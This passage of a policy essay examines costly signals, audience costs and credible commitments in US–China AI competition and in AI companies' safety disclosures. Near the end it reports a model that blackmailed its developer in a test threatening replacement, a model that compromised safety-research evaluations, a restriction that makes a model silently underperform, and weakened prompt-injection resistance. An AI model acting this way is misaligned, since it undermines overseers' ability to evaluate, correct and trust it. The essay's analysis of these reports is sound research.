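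Congress could make it harder for a president to start a war alone. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and generally to stop within 60 days, but the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under that law. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined largely as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons could last an hour and involve no troops, so any new law would need a wider definition.

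Congressional oversight of covert action also has gaps. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. But in extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give no advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline and ending the exception that lets the president keep the full committees uninformed for more than 180 days.

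A law would last longer than a presidential promise, but these reforms mainly inform Congress, and China wouldn't know what was said in secret briefings. It would have to trust American legislators to object to an attack on an adversary before it was over. The reforms would probably add some audience costs, but far less than the 50 in the example.

The president could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. But the Pentagon has recently sent the opposite message. Quaranto quotes Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".

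### When the rival is unsure

These modest measures look more useful when the rival is uncertain. In the game, the rival knows that the United States will get a decisive lead. A real government would be unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would then want to trample anyone. If these three probabilities are independent, the chance of being trampled is their product, and the rival in the example still attacks only if that chance is above 20 percent.

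| The rival's estimate | Before rapid AI progress | After rapid AI progress | After progress and some reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead is possible | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| The United States would get it | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| The United States would use it to trample | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Overall danger | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Does the rival attack? | No | Yes | No |

In the last column, the United States prevents a war by lowering one estimate from 40 to 30 percent. If a decisive lead were certain, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 20 percent.

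The rival may also expect any lead to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up or gain an advantage elsewhere. The leading state's restraint would then have to last only until the rival did so. A commitment that will probably survive the next two elections could be enough, which would make type shift a much smaller problem.

The game also leaves out the chance that an attack fails. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the rival in the example would attack only if it put the danger above 40 percent. This threshold also depends on the cost of war. Patell and Guest assume that a rival would rather fight than be trampled, but war against a nuclear power might be almost as bad as being trampled. If war cost 80 instead of 20 and an attack was sure to succeed, the rival would attack only if it put the danger above 80 percent.

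### Deterrence instead of trust

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligent AI against them. It says that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that Hendrycks helped devise. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first in limited ways and then more severely.

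They argue that sabotage is practical. The largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They propose treating fully automated AI research as a warning line, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. States that can threaten each other's projects would also have a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually support a firmer agreement.

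Patell and Guest's game supports Hendrycks and Khoja's position when a decisive lead is certain and the penalty for using it is small. But Patell and Guest point out that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering whether a state could deliberately build it. Partial trust may be enough when, as in the table, the rival is uncertain.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because intelligence about the other's progress is unreliable and there is no obvious threshold. He fears that each side would grow increasingly paranoid as it watched the other and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that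 poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the risk.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Because promises alone would not be enough, the proposal also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and protection against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, and its strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

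Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening data centers so that nobody gains by striking first, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening can look like a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project and also rejected transparency and negotiation, they would treat this as ample evidence of belligerent intentions. Even a restrained state would want to protect its AI industry, though, so hardening alone reveals little about a state's intentions. A state that left its data centers exposed would signal restraint more strongly, because its rivals could punish it for breaking its word, but it would also be vulnerable to rivals that attacked for other reasons.

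Another way to avoid the problem is to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They make verification central because the two governments don't trust each other. A rival would no longer have to predict how the United States would behave with overwhelming power, but it would still need to know that nobody was building a powerful system in secret.

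### Doubts that preventive war is likely

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientific discoveries take time to test, and new products take time to manufacture. If Mazarr is right, there may be no single moment when a rival must choose between attacking and submitting. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. However, the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic makes it less safe to assume a long transition, though it doesn't prove that a sudden leap is coming.

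*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) cites the idea that superintelligence could create openings for a disarming preventive strike as an example of hype about military AI. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which Lonergan co-wrote, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons still deter attack. It recommends "restraint", by which it means a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy.

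In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of preventive war to be low. They found that a state was more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on highly capable AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

In Patell and Guest's game, only the state that is behind can start a preventive war, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader is more likely to attack. The promise that Patell and Guest study would not rule out such an attack, because the United States could bomb a rival's data centers to protect its lead without threatening the rival's survival. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI programs would forbid such a strike, but a leader afraid of losing its monopoly would have a strong reason to break it.

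## How audiences read and misread the signals

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival works out what a promise would cost an aggressive state and adjusts its beliefs accordingly. Real audiences may reason less carefully. In experiments, people respond to the cost of a signal, but often only when the cost is large, and their existing opinion of the sender affects how they interpret it.

### Quek's four experiments

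In December 2017, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", which made 12 groups of about 140 people. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

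| Kind of cost | Average score at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, participants found the expensive threat (cost 10) significantly more credible than either the cheap one (2) or the free one (0). With installment costs, the expensive threat was significantly more credible than the cheap one (p = 0.040) but not than the free one (p = 0.147). Reducible costs were the only type for which each increase in cost raised credibility significantly. Quek made 12 comparisons, and that many would often produce a p-value near 0.04 by chance. The evidence for installment costs is therefore weak, as is the evidence for the tied-hands increase from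 0 to 10 (p = 0.035). The evidence for the tied-hands increase from 2 to 10 is much stronger (p = 0.001).

For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 worked no better than no cost. The scores fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's idea that a small signal can look half-hearted. Participants knew the scale went up to 10, so they could see 2 was a small payment. People who read about a company's safety budget usually have nothing to compare it with.

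Scores in different rows are hard to compare. Every threat in the first column had a cost of zero, yet the averages range from 3.11 to 4.45, probably because the wording differed. The tied-hands group read that X would pay "a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat", which may have sounded as if war itself would cost X nothing. The scores of 4.91 and 4.95 therefore don't show that tied hands and reducible costs work equally well. Within a row, only the numbers changed, so the differences show the effect of the cost. These changes are only roughly comparable across rows, since the tied-hands scores started high and had less room to rise.

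Reducible costs had a surprisingly large effect. A refund of 10 for following through gives X the same incentive as a penalty of 10 for backing down, but the refund moved opinions four times as far. Quek suggests that audiences may especially notice the prospect of recovering a payment, and leaves the explanation to future research. The experiment tested only full refunds. If the result applies to AI, a developer might gain more trust from a refundable deposit than from a promise with an equally large penalty.

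In an earlier study, Quek had participants play a signaling game for money. Determined senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. The cost in that game was only 2 on the same scale, so the result fits the later finding that small sunk costs don't persuade receivers.

These results apply only loosely to AI companies and their safety pledges. Participants had no earlier opinion of Country X and knew exactly what it had paid, whereas nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company's delays cost. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not regulators or intelligence analysts, although Quek cites a study in which an elite group responded to costly signals much as the public did.

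The most important difference is that X was making a threat, whereas a safety pledge is a form of reassurance.

### What the audience already believes

*Quick on the Draw*, a study of negativity bias among Americans, points out that most experiments on costly signals have tested hostile signals and few have tested reassurance. One exception is *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019), which used two survey experiments to study how Americans interpreted signals connected with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to *motivated skepticism*, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

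Suppose one observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a developer is careful, and another puts the chance at 20 percent. The developer then delays a model. If both observers think a careful developer is three times as likely as a careless one to delay, their estimates should rise to about 88 and 43 percent, and the gap between them should shrink from 50 points to about 45. But if the second observer thinks a careless developer would be equally likely to delay, perhaps for publicity, their estimate stays at 20 percent and the gap grows to about 68 points.

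An observer who dismisses a model's delayed release as publicity isn't necessarily irrational, since careless developers may well delay models for that reason. The skepticism would be motivated if the observer chose this explanation because it protected an existing opinion. A developer could respond with signals that are hard to explain away, such as letting a known critic inspect its work.

The sender's power also affects how people read its assurances. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine a dispute in which China made a demand and promised restraint if the United States complied. They varied China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Participants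 were more willing to comply when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

This experiment is closer to the AI case than Quek's, although the assurance still came with a threat. It suggests that a developer or state will find it harder to reassure others as its lead grows, so it should start building a record of restraint early. It can also lose that record. Cebul and colleagues describe how Libya's Muammar Gaddafi obtained assurances that the United States would not press for regime change before he dismantled his nuclear program in 2003. The United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011. If it now asks another government to rely on its restraint in AI, that government can point to this case.

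Leaders and their advisers may also pay attention to different evidence. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how states assess their adversaries' intentions, political leaders sometimes overlook costly signals in favor of less costly but more vivid information, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons. A rival's warm assurance about AI at a summit might impress a president while analysts count the chips in the rival's data centers. Each could reach a confident conclusion without considering how costly the assurance would be for a dishonest sender.

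### The dispute over audience costs

Tied-hands signals depend on somebody imposing a penalty, and scholars disagree about how often anyone does. Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found "little evidence" that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Cebul and colleagues cite a concern, raised by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard among others, that audience costs may be "impotent signaling tools".

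Other research supports the theory. In survey experiments that Quek cites, tying hands made a threat more credible, and further studies suggest that audience costs matter in authoritarian states as well as democracies. The evidence on promises of restraint is mixed. Cebul and colleagues cite a study in which leaders were penalized for entering a conflict after publicly promising to stay out, but some of the experiments Yoder cites found no penalty for breaking an assurance.

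The survey and historical evidence may be less contradictory than they seem. Researchers can tell survey respondents plainly that a leader broke a promise, but in a real crisis the leader can dispute what the promise meant or say that circumstances have changed. Historians, meanwhile, will see no penalty when leaders keep their word for fear of one. But Trachtenberg also found it hard to identify any case in which audience costs had played much of a role, so unseen penalties are unlikely to explain the whole result.

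Voters' party loyalties can weaken the penalty further. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, describes a survey in which half the respondents were told to imagine Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. All of them then read about the president's response to a crisis with an adversary. Respondents tended to approve of the response if the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same response if the president was from the other party. IGCC reports that the effect was stronger among committed partisans.

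If voters judge AI policy in the same way, a president who breaks a promise of restraint will draw criticism mainly from people who already opposed the president. A foreign government should therefore expect a smaller penalty than the size of the electorate suggests. A company's customers are probably less partisan than voters, but most know much less about its promises.

### Signals that are hard to fake

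In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock asks how an act comes to signal good intentions. She uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behavior spreads when people copy whatever succeeds. On this view, a signal's meaning depends on the circumstances in which people send it, not only on what the sender intended.

Some signals are much harder to fake than others. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't easily do the same. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have bright colors too. Rosenstock argues that cost and difficulty of faking serve the same purpose. In a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, players could apologize after letting a partner down. Cooperation could survive false apologies if apologizing was costly or hard to fake, but only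 if players met repeatedly and some were willing to risk accepting an apology. A company that pauses training after its models break into other organizations' computers is making a similar apology.

Publishing results that favor a competitor is a fairly hard signal to fake. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with its own methods and reported that o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the evaluations, though it refused requests somewhat more often. A company that only wanted to look superior would have had good reason to withhold this result. But Anthropic chose the tests, and the results were only partly favorable to OpenAI.

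Context also changes what a signal means. A company's list of ethical principles may be a sincere statement by the employees who wrote it and still give outsiders no information about what the company will do. Companies can also mislead without lying, such as by publicizing a good result and omitting a related bad one. Readers normally assume that a speaker has given them the relevant facts in fair proportion. Rosenstock warns that developers may benefit from the same assumption when they publish through academic or government channels, because readers expect information from those channels rather than marketing.

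Vague terms are especially easy to abuse. A shop that sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5 will soon lose its customers' trust, but one that sells rice by the "unit" and gradually shrinks the unit may get away with it. Phrases such as "robust internal controls" similarly allow AI companies to do less over time while making the same claim.

A signal can also lose its meaning once people start to reward it. Rosenstock cites *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a well-known story, British colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. AI companies have a similar incentive to train models to do well on whichever safety tests customers and regulators watch. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that a model with a good benchmark score may not behave reliably or make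 trustworthy decisions in the real world. Using many different measures helps because a company would have to manipulate all of them.

Rosenstock also questions whether outsiders should concentrate on credible commitments. They may lack the power to demand a commitment, and AI work is so complex that they may be unable to tell whether a company has kept one. Asking for promises also makes the promises harder to believe, because every company wants the credit for promising without having to follow through. She suggests looking for broader signs of trustworthiness, including those a company gives off in its ordinary work. Such signs would show whether the company is competent, whether it knows others are relying on it, and whether that reliance affects its decisions.

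Judging a company by its ordinary conduct is useful where promises are vague or nobody can enforce them. For example, how a company treats an employee who reports a problem may reveal more than its published principles. But trustworthiness can't replace a commitment when a company's leadership may change, and a court can't enforce a good reputation. Companies also start to behave for show once they know that outsiders are grading their conduct. Rosenstock prefers to design demands so that behaving well is the easiest way to meet them, which is close to what a good tied-hands pledge or deposit is meant to do.

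### One act with several audiences

An AI company can't choose who interprets its actions. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the American and Chinese governments, while many others suspected that Anthropic had restricted the model to market it.

A single safeguard can reassure one group and worry another. According to *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organization Forethought, Anthropic wrote in the system card of June 2026 that using its model Fable for "frontier LLM development" would violate its terms of service. If a monitoring program detected such use, the model's performance would silently get worse. A regulator worried about AI systems that speed up AI research might welcome this limit, while a competitor could see it as a way to hold back other developers. Forethought saw a threat to the public's reasonable confidence in how AI models behave, since users can't easily tell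 whether a model is performing as well as it can.

Anthropic disclosed this restriction itself, which is evidence of candor. But customers also learned from the disclosure that the company was willing to make a model underperform without warning them. A visible refusal would have limited the same use without giving other customers as much reason to doubt their results.

Disclosure can also make a company look worse than its less open competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it reported that Opus would try to blackmail its developer in a carefully constructed test that threatened it with replacement. thezvi complained in *Claude 4 You* that many people saw the finding out of context and thought Anthropic had designed or approved of the behavior. He argued that OpenAI's o3 would do the same with far less provocation. If he is right, people who judged the two companies by what they had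 read would have blamed the one that looked harder for problems.

This kind of misreading raises the penalty for honesty and, like a false accusation in the small model, can lead a careful developer to publish less. A company can reduce the risk of being misread by explaining how artificial a test was and how competitors' models performed on it, though a short news report may leave both out.

Governments and companies can also confuse an audience by sending different messages. CSET argues that commitments from public and private leaders are more credible when they are compatible. A foreign government that hears American companies call for a slower pace while the president rejects regulation has to guess whose position will prevail. CSET also warns that officials may misinterpret a signal if they don't know enough about the technology. For example, an official who can't judge how dangerous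 a model is can't tell whether withholding it was a sacrifice or a routine precaution.

### Safety warnings as marketing

Critics of AI companies often argue that warnings about dangerous models are really advertisements or attempts to shape regulation. Both motives are plausible. A warning about a model's power also advertises the model, and a company gives up little by issuing the warning if it keeps developing the model.

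A large developer may also benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors or suit its existing practices. Even a careless company would therefore have good reason to warn about the danger and then offer to help write the rules.

The way companies present their findings gives the critics some support. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to results that Anthropic reported beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI safety institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to actively work against attempts to evaluate it. Its protection had also weakened against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in text the model reads. Simula called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favorably than the evidence justified.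 It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

But the same findings count against the idea that safety reports are only marketing, since an advertiser would have little reason to tell customers that a product undermines safety research. Anthropic published the results in the card, including those from an outside government body, which allowed critics to use them.

Warnings can also harm the company that gives them by frightening customers, providing evidence for lawsuits or persuading a government to intervene. A company that calls its models dangerous makes it easier to justify a ban like the one in June on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, though that ban may not have been a response to Anthropic's warnings.

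The argument about regulation is also weaker than it appears. California's SB 53 puts little direct burden on start-ups, because its main duties apply only to large developers. Companies also lobbied for a shorter federal testing period, which is hard to reconcile with wanting heavy regulation but fits with preferring mild rules that improve a company's image without delaying its products.

A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so a company that benefits from one isn't necessarily lying. A warning is better evidence of sincerity if a careless company would have been unlikely to give it. A careless company would readily announce that its model was powerful enough to be dangerous, but it would be much less willing to announce that the model deceives its users or resists testing, because those faults make the product less attractive.

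By this standard, Anthropic's warnings about Mythos's hacking abilities are weaker evidence of careful intent than its reports of blackmail and compromised safety research, although withholding the model also cost the company some revenue. Those embarrassing findings would be even stronger evidence if Anthropic gave them as much prominence as its reassuring conclusions, or let the outside testers write the summary.
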